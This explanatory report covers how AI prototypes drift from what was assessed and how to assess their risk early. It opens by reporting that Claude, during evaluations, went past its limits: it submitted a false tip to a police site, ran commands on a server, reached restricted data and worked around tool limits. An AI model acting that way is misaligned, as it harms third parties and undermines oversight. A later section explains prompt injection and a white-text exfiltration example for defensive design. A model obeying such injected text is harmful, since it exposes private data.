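Models can cause problems during ordinary tasks as well as in cybersecurity tests, which involve risky actions by design. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. According to a summary by the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases that Anthropic describes in detail arose during tasks such as searching the web, analyzing scientific data, filling in forms and collecting data.

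Many office prototypes do the same kinds of work. The tests gave the model a live internet connection, and some instructions did not clearly state which sites it should work on, what it was allowed to do there or where the network's limits were. This setup works only if the model stops where a sensible person would.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records list the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

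In other cases Claude submitted a form on another government website when it should have stopped first, ran commands on a server, reached data that the owner had restricted, or exceeded the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. This is hard to detect with a test that checks only the finished work, because the model may score well precisely by ignoring the restriction.

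Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The break-ins had also involved a false assumption about the setup, since the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Philadelphia's police took the false tip more seriously than "minimal" suggests, and said technology companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

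Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the ban will last until the company has checked its security and monitoring. Anthropic is also changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. It thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but recognizes that people give models vague tasks every day. It therefore also relies on other safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen for unwanted behavior).

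Cutting off the web makes the tests safer but less like the work customers will give the model. A thousand clean runs on imitation websites would support a bound of 0.3% for imitation websites, and a weaker conclusion about real ones. The housing office will have the same difficulty when it adds email in week 10. It should first test the assistant on invented applicants with sending switched off. That will show what the assistant writes, but not how it handles a reply from a real applicant who is angry, has misunderstood the first message and has attached somebody else's payslip.

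## How do prototypes drift away from what was assessed?

By week 14 the housing assistant has twelve times as many users as in week 2. It now runs on a different model, reads case files, drafts recommendations on people's applications and can send email. Managers approved most of these changes one at a time, and the vendor made another. Each change had a sensible reason, but nobody at the office chose to swap the system it had assessed for this one.

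CERRE sorts such changes into four layers, as a possible basis for EU guidance on updates to high-risk systems. The layers are the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organization's arrangements for oversight and responsibility. The system layer is broad, and includes new tools, new data sources, rewritten instructions and software that lets a model act in several steps. It helps to split this layer in two, because the data a system works from can change without anyone touching the system, while somebody has to grant it a tool or a permission. Purpose and users need entries of their own, since either can change while all four layers stay the same. (CERRE treats a change of purpose separately, and one of its recruitment examples involves a wider group of applicants.)

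That makes seven kinds of drift. The last column of the table is a judgment about a typical small team, and a company that keeps good logs would do better.

| What changes | Who usually causes it | Would the team notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managers, or staff who find new uses | Yes if someone announces it, rarely if habits change |
| Users and affected people | Managers who extend access | It can count accounts, but not the people affected |
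| Data | The team, or whoever maintains the source | It knows what it connected, but may miss new contents |
| Model | Usually the vendor | Only if the vendor announces it or the team retests |
| Tools and permissions | The team or the IT department | Usually |
| Safeguards | The team or the vendor | It notices its own edits, but may see them as repairs |
| Human oversight | Reviewers and their managers | Rarely, because the written procedure stays the same |

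### How each kind of drift happens

It used to be hard to change a system's purpose by accident. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers once built a separate model for each problem. Anyone who wanted a loan-approval model to do another job had to collect new data and train a new model, and colleagues would have noticed. With a general-purpose model, a clerk can change the purpose by typing a different question. The team will hear about a new use if a manager announces it, but probably won't hear that six clerks have started asking the model whether applicants sound truthful.

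New users can get much worse results from the same model. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation for Australia's medical device regulator, quotes figures showing that language models on their own identified the right condition in 95% of medical scenarios, while participants using the models identified relevant conditions in less than 35%. The five housing staff who had the assistant in week 2 may have learned which questions it handles badly, but the 55 who joined later have not.

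The people affected are harder to keep track of than the users because they never log in. If the office gives the assistant to its homelessness team, its answers start to affect people sleeping in their cars, whom the original assessment may not have considered.

People who have never heard of the assistant can change the data it uses. Suppose it reads a shared folder of policy documents, and a colleague in another department saves a draft there for comment. The next morning the assistant quotes the draft's income limit, which the city has not adopted. The team knows it connected the folder but has no particular reason to look inside every day.

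A vendor can change a model without replacing it. CERRE's list of such changes includes further training on new data or on people's ratings of the model's answers, making the model unlearn something, and distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If the product keeps its old name, the office may learn of the change only by noticing odd answers.

Teams usually know about new tools and permissions, since someone has to set them up, but they may not notice permissions that the system inherits. If the assistant logs in through a shared staff account, and the IT department later gives that account access to rent payments, the assistant can read them too.

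Changes to safeguards often look like repairs. Suppose the office has a filter that blocks any question mentioning violence. Staff who help victims of domestic abuse complain that they can't use the assistant, so the team loosens the filter. The looser filter also lets through a question about where somebody's former partner now lives. The team may not realize it has accepted a risk, because it remembers the change as fixing a fault.

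Human oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Say a clerk spends two hours a day checking the assistant's draft recommendations. If the number of drafts rises from 20 a day to 80, the time for each falls from six minutes to 90 seconds, although under the procedure, a clerk still reviews every draft. CERRE also counts a transfer of responsibility for monitoring as an organizational change. Such a transfer can happen when the only person who read the logs moves to another job.

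One reason teams miss so much of this, according to Piorkowski and colleagues, is that knowledge about an AI system is spread over many people who join and leave at different stages. No one of them is likely to know enough about the whole system. In the housing office, the IT department knows about the shared account, the homelessness team knows who its clients are, and the clerk knows how long 90 seconds is in practice, but the person who wrote the assessment may know none of this.

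### Changes that spread to other parts

Piorkowski and colleagues recommend identifying risks separately for the use, its context, the data, the model and the prompt. An organization that puts the same model to a new use would already know the model's risks and need to examine only the new use and context. That would save a good deal of money. The approach works well for listing hazards, since a model that sometimes invents facts when it summarizes policies may also invent them when it summarizes case files.

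It works less well for how often the hazard occurs or how much harm it does. CERRE illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary hospital. One AI system estimates each patient's risk of dying or having major complications within 30 days of surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises an alarm if their vital signs get worse. To avoid too many false alarms, it uses looser limits for patients the first system rated low-risk.

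The vendor of the first system now recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows the vendor's existing plan for such changes. But a woman of 78 who would have been rated high-risk last month may be rated low-risk today, so the ward system waits for a larger fall in her blood pressure before it calls a nurse. That may be right for her, but the hospital doesn't know, because it validated the ward system with the old ratings. The ward system itself is unchanged, and its vendor may not know about the new ratings.

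The housing assistant could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If staff use its summaries to decide which applications a senior officer sees first, a new model that writes shorter summaries could change their choices.

### Scope drift and data drift

Engineers often use "drift" more narrowly to mean data drift, a statistical change in a system's inputs compared with the data its developers trained or tested it on. This can happen while the system, its purpose and its users stay the same.

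Suppose the housing office sorts staff questions by topic. In March, 50% are about the waiting list, 30% about repairs and 20% about transfers. In November the shares are 35%, 50% and 15%. A simple measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute changes:

½ × (|50 − 35| + |30 − 50| + |20 − 15|) = 20 percentage points

A fifth of November's questions would have to switch topic for the mix to match March's. The likely cause is cold weather and broken boilers. The assistant's overall accuracy might fall if it is worse at answering questions about repairs, but it is still doing the job the office assessed.

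Scope drift can happen without data drift. If the clerk stops reading the drafts, the measure stays at zero because the questions have not changed. The two can also happen together. If every question was about policy in week 2 and a fifth are about individual case files by week 6, the measure is again 20 points. A program can raise an alarm at 20 points, but someone has to read the questions to tell whether the change came from a cold winter or from using the prototype for a new purpose.

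The usual fix for data drift is to retrain the model on recent data. Retraining changes the model, so it is also a kind of scope drift. As CERRE notes of hiring tools, it may change how well the model works for some groups of people relative to others.

### Function creep and ordinary innovation

Scholars of technology and surveillance have long used the term "function creep" for systems that expand beyond their original purpose. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications used the term every year, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is supposed to do.

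The housing assistant illustrates this definition. In week 5 it starts to summarize applications. One clerk asks for the most important facts first, and another wants the points for and against each applicant. Someone then suggests ending with a sentence on whether the points favor the applicant overall. Each version looks like a slightly better summary, so the change is imperceptible. By the end, though, the assistant is judging people's claims to a home, which is a different kind of activity. The change is contestable because applicants, staff or city councilors could reasonably object if they knew about it.

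Innovation can change a system as much as function creep does. For Koops, function creep differs because it causes concern partly through people not sufficiently acknowledging the change as transformative, and so not discussing it. If the council had debated the draft recommendations and voted for them, the same software would count as innovation, though it might still be a bad idea. A team therefore can't use the definition to judge whether a new use is harmful, but can use it to identify a missing discussion and then hold it.

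An essay from the AI Now Institute, a US research organization, describes function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems work, since the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features, and criticizes treating it as an exception. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, had already called it an inherent feature of innovation. This must be right as a forecast for general-purpose models, because vendors sell them for their breadth. It is compatible with Koops's definition, since something can happen all the time and still go undiscussed. But it weakens the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a new use.

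Scope drift is a broader term than function creep. When the vendor replaces the housing assistant's model in week 8, the assistant still does the same job, so there is no function creep, but the office's test results are out of date.

### Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, funded researchers to build a chatbot called Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the version the researchers tested could give only a limited number of prewritten replies. The researchers could therefore read every reply it could give. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they had chosen prewritten replies because AI wasn't ready for people at risk of eating disorders.

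In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot Tessa for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its replies soon included advice to lose one or two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline within 24 hours.

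The two organizations disagree about whether NEDA approved the upgrade. Cass's founder said that it was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused. Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* quotes a NEDA statement that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Neither side mentions a new assessment after the upgrade, and if NEDA's account is true, NEDA could not have asked for one.

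One warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity reported that Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks over chips. Cass said this text was prewritten, not produced by generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If both are right, somebody changed the script after the researchers tested it. Cass also said that the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines early in 2023, and that Cass dealt with it as soon as NEDA complained. NEDA's chief executive did not know which event Cass meant. People seem to have corrected individual answers without asking how a scripted chatbot had come to produce them.

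NEDA itself changed the circumstances in which people would use Tessa. In March 2023 it told volunteers that it was closing its helpline, which tens of thousands of people contacted each year, and would expand its use of AI through Tessa. It later said that these were separate decisions, that its announcements might have confused the two, and that it had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection as the helpline. Even so, someone who got bad advice from Tessa after the closure would have had one fewer place to check it. A review of only the vendor's changes to Tessa, or only the helpline's closure, would have missed their combined effect.

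### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore's TraceTogether program used a phone app or a small token to trace contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The devices recorded which other devices had been nearby, but not their location. They encrypted this record and deleted it after 25 days. In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the data would be used "purely for contact tracing. Period." (Vulcan Post, 2021).

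On 4 January 2021 another minister, Tan (2021), told parliament in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the police could obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data. The Criminal Procedure Code gave them this power by letting them order someone to hand over their phone or token. The next day Balakrishnan (2021) admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that he had not thought of the code when he made his earlier remarks.

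It is debatable whether this was drift, because nobody had altered the software and the ministers described the police power as an existing one. The public description of the system was too narrow from the start, so the case is at least partly a mistake in the original assessment. A lawyer reading the design in early 2020 could have found that mistake without any testing. But for the people carrying the tokens, the purpose had changed. The day after the disclosure, Balakrishnan put participation at 78% of residents, so nearly all the participants must have joined while the earlier promise still stood.

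The government reassessed quickly once the matter was public. By 8 January it had acknowledged its error and consulted lawyers, journalists and technology experts. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) announced a law limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious offense. In Koops's terms, the government had acknowledged the change and opened it to debate, but only after people had handed over their data.

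Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, reported that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder committed in May 2020. The feared expansion of police use had therefore not happened by April 2022, but the promise had still been wrong, and that one investigation broke it.

Prins also raises the concern that function creep leads to a loss of data quality. Data can be good enough for the purpose that people assessed but too poor for the next one. For example, two phones running TraceTogether can exchange signals through a thin wall. An unnecessary COVID-19 test does little harm, but a detective who assumes that the owners met could question the wrong person.

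### Medical scribes that start to diagnose

Digital scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the notes. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices, including software. *Digital Scribes*, the TGA's page for stakeholders in its review, says these "once simple transcription tools" are rapidly gaining features such as clinical inferences and diagnostic suggestions.

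A very small change can turn an AI scribe into a medical device. Under guidance from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), a scribe is not a medical device if it only records, transcribes and summarizes, or if it suggests a billing or records code for a condition the doctor has named. If the doctor says "type 2 diabetes", the scribe can offer the matching code. But if the doctor mentions only thirst, tiredness and a high blood sugar reading, and the scribe offers the same code, it has inferred a diagnosis. A supplier might cause this change by rewriting a few lines of instructions, and on the screen it would look like a better coding feature.

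The TGA gives the example of a scribe with an option to add "insights", such as possible diagnoses, to its summary. That scribe is a medical device even if the supplier adds a disclaimer. A plain summarizing tool can become a medical device without any new code if its maker starts advertising it as a guide to diagnosis. Suppliers have to check regularly whether their changes affect the tool's intended purpose. Doctors should also check whether updates have added new functions.

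Many suppliers of AI medical scribes had probably not checked whether their products were medical devices before Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) reviewed them. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and then examined the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. The TGA noted that many of the products were originally designed and marketed for transcription and administrative work, and that some suppliers "may not have previously considered" the rules.

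Developers of AI scribes maintained that their products were for summarizing notes, but users had noticed them doing more. According to RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, published by Australia's college of general practitioners, an earlier TGA report found that users said scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had identified. A team that wants to know how its prototype has changed could ask the people who use it every day.

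In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, a senior TGA official, said the review of AI scribes had found "scope creep" and a lack of monitoring controls. Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the TGA was moving from education to action against suppliers whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval. Makers still describe their scribes as administrative tools, according to Information Age.

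NHS England and the UK's medical device regulator have told English hospitals to expect this kind of change. Their joint letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), asks for a process to review any new function that might alter a scribe's legal status, and for contracts that let hospitals manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the model. It also tells hospitals to buy scribes that can connect to patient records. The two bodies expect later versions to help order medicines and tests. If hospitals carry out those reviews, the result will be closer to innovation than to function creep, even if the scribes end up doing much more than transcription.

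### How common is drift?

The Australian review is the only one of these cases that counts products, but its count supports only a limited conclusion. Eight of the 12 scribes reviewed were medical devices, but the TGA chose the most popular scribes, which may have more features than the rest. If each of the about 100 suppliers sells one scribe, the share across the market could be anywhere from 8%, if no others are medical devices, to 98%, if all the unexamined scribes and the two uncertain ones are. The finding is still serious because the popular products matter most to patients.

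The share that drifted is harder to estimate, because some of the eight may have offered diagnostic suggestions from their first release and so broken the rules without drifting. The review compared functions with a legal definition, so being among the eight does not mean that a scribe harmed someone.

Tessa and TraceTogether are well documented because something went wrong and people complained. Such cases can show how drift happens, but not how often it ends badly. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prototypes drift and seven of those cause a scandal. News readers would see seven cases of drift, all harmful, although 99% of the drifting prototypes did no comparable damage. If only 14 had drifted, the same seven scandals would mean that drift went badly half the time. The headlines would be the same in both situations, so to tell them apart, someone would have to count the prototypes that drifted harmlessly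 and those that never drifted, which journalists have little reason to cover.

Researchers could measure how often prototypes drift by recording each prototype's written purpose on the day it is approved, then comparing that purpose with a sample of real requests six months later. They would have to include abandoned prototypes, because those that last have had longer to change, and studying them alone would probably overstate drift. The number of pilots that enter production would not be a good measure, because a pilot can enter production unchanged or drift badly while it is still officially a pilot.

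Model updates are easier to measure, because a team can put the same questions to the old model and the new one. It should compare the answers one by one, because a higher total score can include new errors. If the housing office's old model gets 285 of 300 questions right and the new one gets 288, the new model may have corrected 12 answers and got nine wrong that the old one got right. Those nine might all concern tenants fleeing violence.

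## How can risk be assessed while capabilities are unknown?

A team can compare an old model's answers with a new one's only when it has both models and something to test them in. In week 0 the housing office has no prototype, but it has to decide whether to build one and what to connect it to. It can start assessing risk from what it knows would hurt its applicants, from the data and actions it chooses to give the assistant, or from a written list of the conditions it is counting on. None of these requires a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

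### Starting from the harm

Engineers who design weapons and military vehicles regularly assess systems that exist only as a concept. In the US they can follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. (Its current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).)

The work begins with a preliminary hazard list. Soon after a project starts considering possible solutions, the team examines the concept, reads accident reports and lessons learned from similar or older systems, and lists each potential hazard with its causes. In a similar UK Ministry of Defence procedure, the team starts from the planned use and asks what accidents might happen and how. The housing office has no older assistant to learn from, but it has years of complaints and appeals about clerks' mistakes. If clerks have turned families away after using last year's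 income limit, an assistant could lead them to repeat the mistake.

The team then does a preliminary hazard analysis. For each hazard, the team considers what could contribute to it, including bought components, other companies' software, links to other systems and human error. It rates the severity and probability of an accident, uses a table to combine these into a risk level, and proposes ways to reduce the risk. It keeps the first rating on record as a fixed baseline, which the owners of the chat system in CERRE's cases lacked.

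One obvious hazard for the housing office is that the assistant reveals the address of a woman who has fled a violent partner. Someone could die, so the severity is "catastrophic", the worst of four categories. At that severity, a "remote" probability gives a serious risk and an "improbable" one gives a medium risk. But "improbable" generally means less than one in a million, and by the 3/n bound the office would need about three million trials without a disclosure to show that.

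The standard has one more level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings can't move a hazard to this level, but the office can eliminate the hazard on the first day by giving the assistant no access to addresses. The Department of Defense similarly prefers removing a hazard, then changing the design, then adding safety devices, then warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and a team should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. An instruction that forbids the assistant to disclose addresses is closer to this last group, because the assistant could still disclose them.

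For software, the Department of Defense accepts that teams can't base the probability of failure on historical data, so it has them combine severity with the software's degree of control. Software that acts when no one can step in is in the highest of five control categories, while software that only informs people's decisions is usually in the fourth. The combination gives an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of checking.

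The categories concern control over hardware, so they fit a housing office only loosely. An assistant that could email the woman's address to anyone without a clerk's approval would score 1, which requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. An assistant that only advised clerks would score 3 for an equally bad outcome, and the team would not have to analyse the design and code. A team that skips the work required for a score of 1 must record the risk as high. This is a good rule for prototypes because it counts missing evidence against the system.

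*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends building AI risk assessments on this standard, but explains why some of the required checks are less informative for AI. Reading the code of ordinary software can show what it will do, whereas the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf regards estimating the likelihood of AI failures as an open problem.

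Even with better mathematics, a team that starts from harm by reading old accident reports and thinking about the planned use will mostly find hazards in that use that resemble past ones. In week 0, the housing office would probably list wrong answers and leaked files, but it might not list unfair rankings of applicants, because nobody is planning to rank applicants.

### Starting from the permissions

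The permissions method assumes that a model can do anything its data and actions allow, instead of forecasting what it can do. The office lists everything the assistant can read and every action it can take. This list should be based on what the assistant's login actually gives it access to. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized. The office also lists everyone whose text can reach the model, because a letter from an applicant may influence it as much as a question from a clerk.

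For each permission, the office then asks what would happen if the model used it as badly as possible, whether by mistake or because somebody had tricked it. It rates the severity of that result and ignores the probability. If it can't accept the result, it withholds the permission or requires a person's approval. (Security teams reason in a similar way when they use threat modeling methods such as STRIDE.)

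This part of the assessment gives an upper limit on the harm that the assistant can do through its own actions. The limit doesn't change when the vendor replaces the model in week 8, because the permissions are the same, so the office doesn't have to redo this part.

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart, mainly because of prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. Software developer Simon Willison has warned of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If a system has all three, an attacker can make the model collect the private data and send it to them.

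Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on this idea and on a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an AI agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with approval from a person or through some other reliable check. In Meta's example, an assistant that manages someone's inbox receives a spam message with instructions to gather private emails and forward them to the attacker. The assistant's developer can prevent the theft by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by having the inbox's owner approve each message to a new recipient.

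The housing assistant in week 0 has none of the three properties, unless a clerk pastes in an applicant's letter. The case files added in week 5 give it two, because they contain private data and letters written by outsiders. Email adds the third in week 10. The office had already used up its allowance in week 5, though the managers who approve email may see it as a small addition. Once the assistant has email, an applicant could add a line of white text to a supporting letter, telling the assistant to send other people's files to an outside address.

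Meta says its rule covers only the worst consequences of prompt injection. The rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An assistant that reads no outside text can still overwrite the wrong case file. Human approval can also fail, since people sometimes confirm a warning without reading it.

### Where the permissions method misleads

Because the permissions method treats every model as equally capable, it overstates the risk of weak ones. The housing office might use a small model to confirm that applicants' documents have arrived, and give it the same email account as a much stronger assistant. The method would assign both the same worst result, a fluent, personal message that persuades a tenant to leave a flat she has a right to keep. The small model could hardly write such a message even if an attacker told it to. If the office refuses email to both,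 it loses a fairly harmless tool.

With a weak system, it is often more useful to ask whether it is good enough for the job. *AI Mismatches* (2025) proposes that teams examine early concepts by comparing the expertise and performance a task requires with what AI can deliver. Moderate performance may be enough to sort mail by topic, since a clerk can move a misplaced letter in seconds, but it isn't enough to work out whether a family will be able to pay its rent. A list of permissions doesn't distinguish these tasks if both need only read access to the same letters.

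Weak systems don't always stay weak, however, so a rating that still holds after a better prompt or a new model will overstate some risk. The office can limit the harm this does by using its worst cases as the Department of Defense uses its software index, which is explicitly not an assessment of risk. A bad worst case would then lead to more testing and closer supervision, and the office would refuse a permission only if it couldn't provide them.

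More seriously, the method misses harm done by people who trust a model's advice. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of sustained use of language models, includes a participant whose model recommended sterilizing laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. The model controlled nothing in the laboratory and could have done this harm only through a person who believed it. Meta's rule also leaves out misinformation in an agent's answers.

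If the housing assistant gives the wrong income limit in week 0 and a clerk believes it, a family may spend the night in a car. The assistant still looks almost harmless by this method, because it can only read policy documents and display text.

The office could correct for this by treating the clerk as part of the system. The Department of Defense likewise counts a person as a component that receives inputs and initiates outputs when it analyzes a subsystem. The assistant's reach would then include what a clerk might do based on its output, such as refusing an application or closing a file. The office would need to limit which actions it counts, since a sufficiently trusting reader might do anything a chatbot suggested. A sensible limit is the decisions that the intended users make in their jobs.

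Even with this correction, rating only the worst single result can miss a large total harm. If the assistant misunderstands how to count child benefit, it will probably make the same mistake for every family with children. Forty families who each wait an extra month for a home may suffer more in total than one family that the office wrongly refuses, but the refusal would come first in a list of worst cases.

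### Saying when the assessment expires

Engineers of automated driving systems state the limits of an assessment by defining an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. Khlaaf, in a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather. She proposes the same kind of boundary, or operating envelope, for AI in general.

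She argues that nobody can, or should have to, assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. A team that deploys a model in several fields should likewise assess each intended use separately.

Khlaaf's envelope has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can come, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the organization's assets. Assessors consider these in combination. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier is trained on images of too few patients with darker skin, so it may mistake their cancers for something benign. Assessors who considered the training data and the patients' race separately could miss this hazard, because it comes from the two together.

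An assumption register turns the envelope into a list of conditions under which the assessment holds. The team records which hazards depend on each condition and what observation would prove it false. The Department of Defense requires analysts to describe their assumptions in a subsystem hazard analysis. It also wants the people who manage risk to hear about changes in users, software, interfaces or missions, for example by taking part in the change approval process.

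An assumption covers more unforeseen changes if it lists everything the system is allowed to do than if it names what is ruled out. If the housing office writes that nobody will connect the assistant to email, it may not react when somebody connects it to rent payments. If it writes that the assistant can read only the policy folder, any new source of data violates the assumption, including one that nobody thought of. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US Defense Department toolkit for responsible AI (RAI), tells teams to consider combinations with technology that doesn't exist yet, and a closed list of permissions is probably the only practical way to do that.

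An operating envelope is easier to enforce on a car than on a chatbot. A car's sensors can detect heavy rain, and its map shows where the highway ends. When a clerk moves from asking an assistant about policy to asking about a particular person's application, the assistant answers just as fluently, so its answer doesn't show that the clerk has gone outside the envelope. If the envelope is so narrow that ordinary work breaks an assumption every week, staff will soon stop reporting the breaches.

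### The housing assistant in week 0

Using these three methods, the office could produce the following table before anyone writes code.

| Hazard | Permissions involved | Assumption | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk turns away an eligible family after a wrong answer | Read the policy folder and show text to staff | Five trained clerks use a tested model and check each rule before acting | More users, a new model, or clerks who stop checking |
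| The assistant quotes a rule that the city has not adopted | Read the policy folder | The folder contains only adopted policies | A draft in the folder |
| Someone learns where a tenant who fled violence lives | None yet | The assistant can read the policy folder and nothing else | Any new data source, or a case file pasted into a question |
| Private details reach the vendor | Send questions to the vendor's computers | Staff leave personal details out | A name or address in the question log |
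| An applicant receives a harmful message | None yet | The assistant can only show text to staff | Any tool that sends or changes something, or clerks who forward answers unread |
| The assistant influences who gets a home | Show text to staff | Staff ask about policy and never about a person's case | A question about one applicant |

The office can accept the risks of revealed addresses and harmful messages for now, because it has withheld the permissions the assistant would need to cause either one directly. It doesn't yet know how often the assistant will give a wrong answer, and it can't eliminate that hazard because the assistant's purpose is to answer questions. In week 0, the office could reasonably decide to build the prototype with only policy documents and test its answers before any clerk relies on them.

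Each of the five later changes invalidates part of the table. The 55 extra users in week 3 and the new model in week 8 affect the row on wrong answers. The case files added in week 5 invalidate the assurance about addresses, and the email access added in week 10 invalidates the one about messages. The draft recommendations in week 14 break the last assumption, though a clerk may have broken it as early as the first morning. The office only had to describe the assistant accurately as it was in week 0, without predicting any of these changes. The table shows that the office hasn't assessed the later versions, but not how dangerous they are.

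### Helping people to imagine uses and harms

The table includes only what somebody thought of. Researchers have built tools to help teams think of more, and *Farsight* (2024) reports a test at Google of one of the best known. While someone writes a prompt for a new AI application, the tool finds reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt, then uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people each use would affect and the ways it might harm them. The suggestions form a tree that the user can edit. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the editable tree.

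The study had 42 participants, half of them software engineers. They first listed, without help, the harms that an email summarizer might cause. Next they examined a tool for detecting toxic text, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide based on existing resources, including one from Microsoft. Fourteen participants used each aid. Finally, they listed the possible harms of an article summarizer, again without help.

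People who used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, and those who used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. At first, most participants thought about how the model might fail. Afterwards, more of them thought about who would use the application and for what, which a list of technical faults covers least well.

It is less clear whether the additional harms were worth listing. Raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With scores this noisy, the study couldn't have detected a modest change in quality. The final task also took place in the same session as the training, so the study doesn't show whether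 the benefit would last even a week.

Farsight's participants had volunteered, but many teams are less willing. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organization that had assessment templates and staff to promote them. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates solely to show clients that it had complied, and did so too late for the assessment to influence the design.

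Nahar and colleagues then used language models to write "sticky stories", which are short, surprising accounts of severe harm from the reader's own kind of product. In one, a maintenance system learns that few people use a building's accessible elevator and keeps postponing its repairs, until the elevator traps a disabled employee for hours. In a study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI, those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm as those who read ordinary generated stories. Ratios this large are easier to reach when the comparison group does very little, but most of the difficulty is in getting reluctant people to do the work at all.

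Other recent results give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) found that stories widened the range of harms that 45 participants considered. When it repeated the exercise with language models as respondents, the diversity of harms, measured by entropy, rose from 1.84 without a story to 3.16 with a full one. This increase is weak evidence about people, because the models may simply have picked up ideas from the story in their prompt. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (2026) describes a toolkit that includes 24 cards pairing values with harms. In a survey of 30 designers and interviews with 12, designers found the toolkit clear and valuable, but this doesn't establish that they would miss fewer harms by using it.

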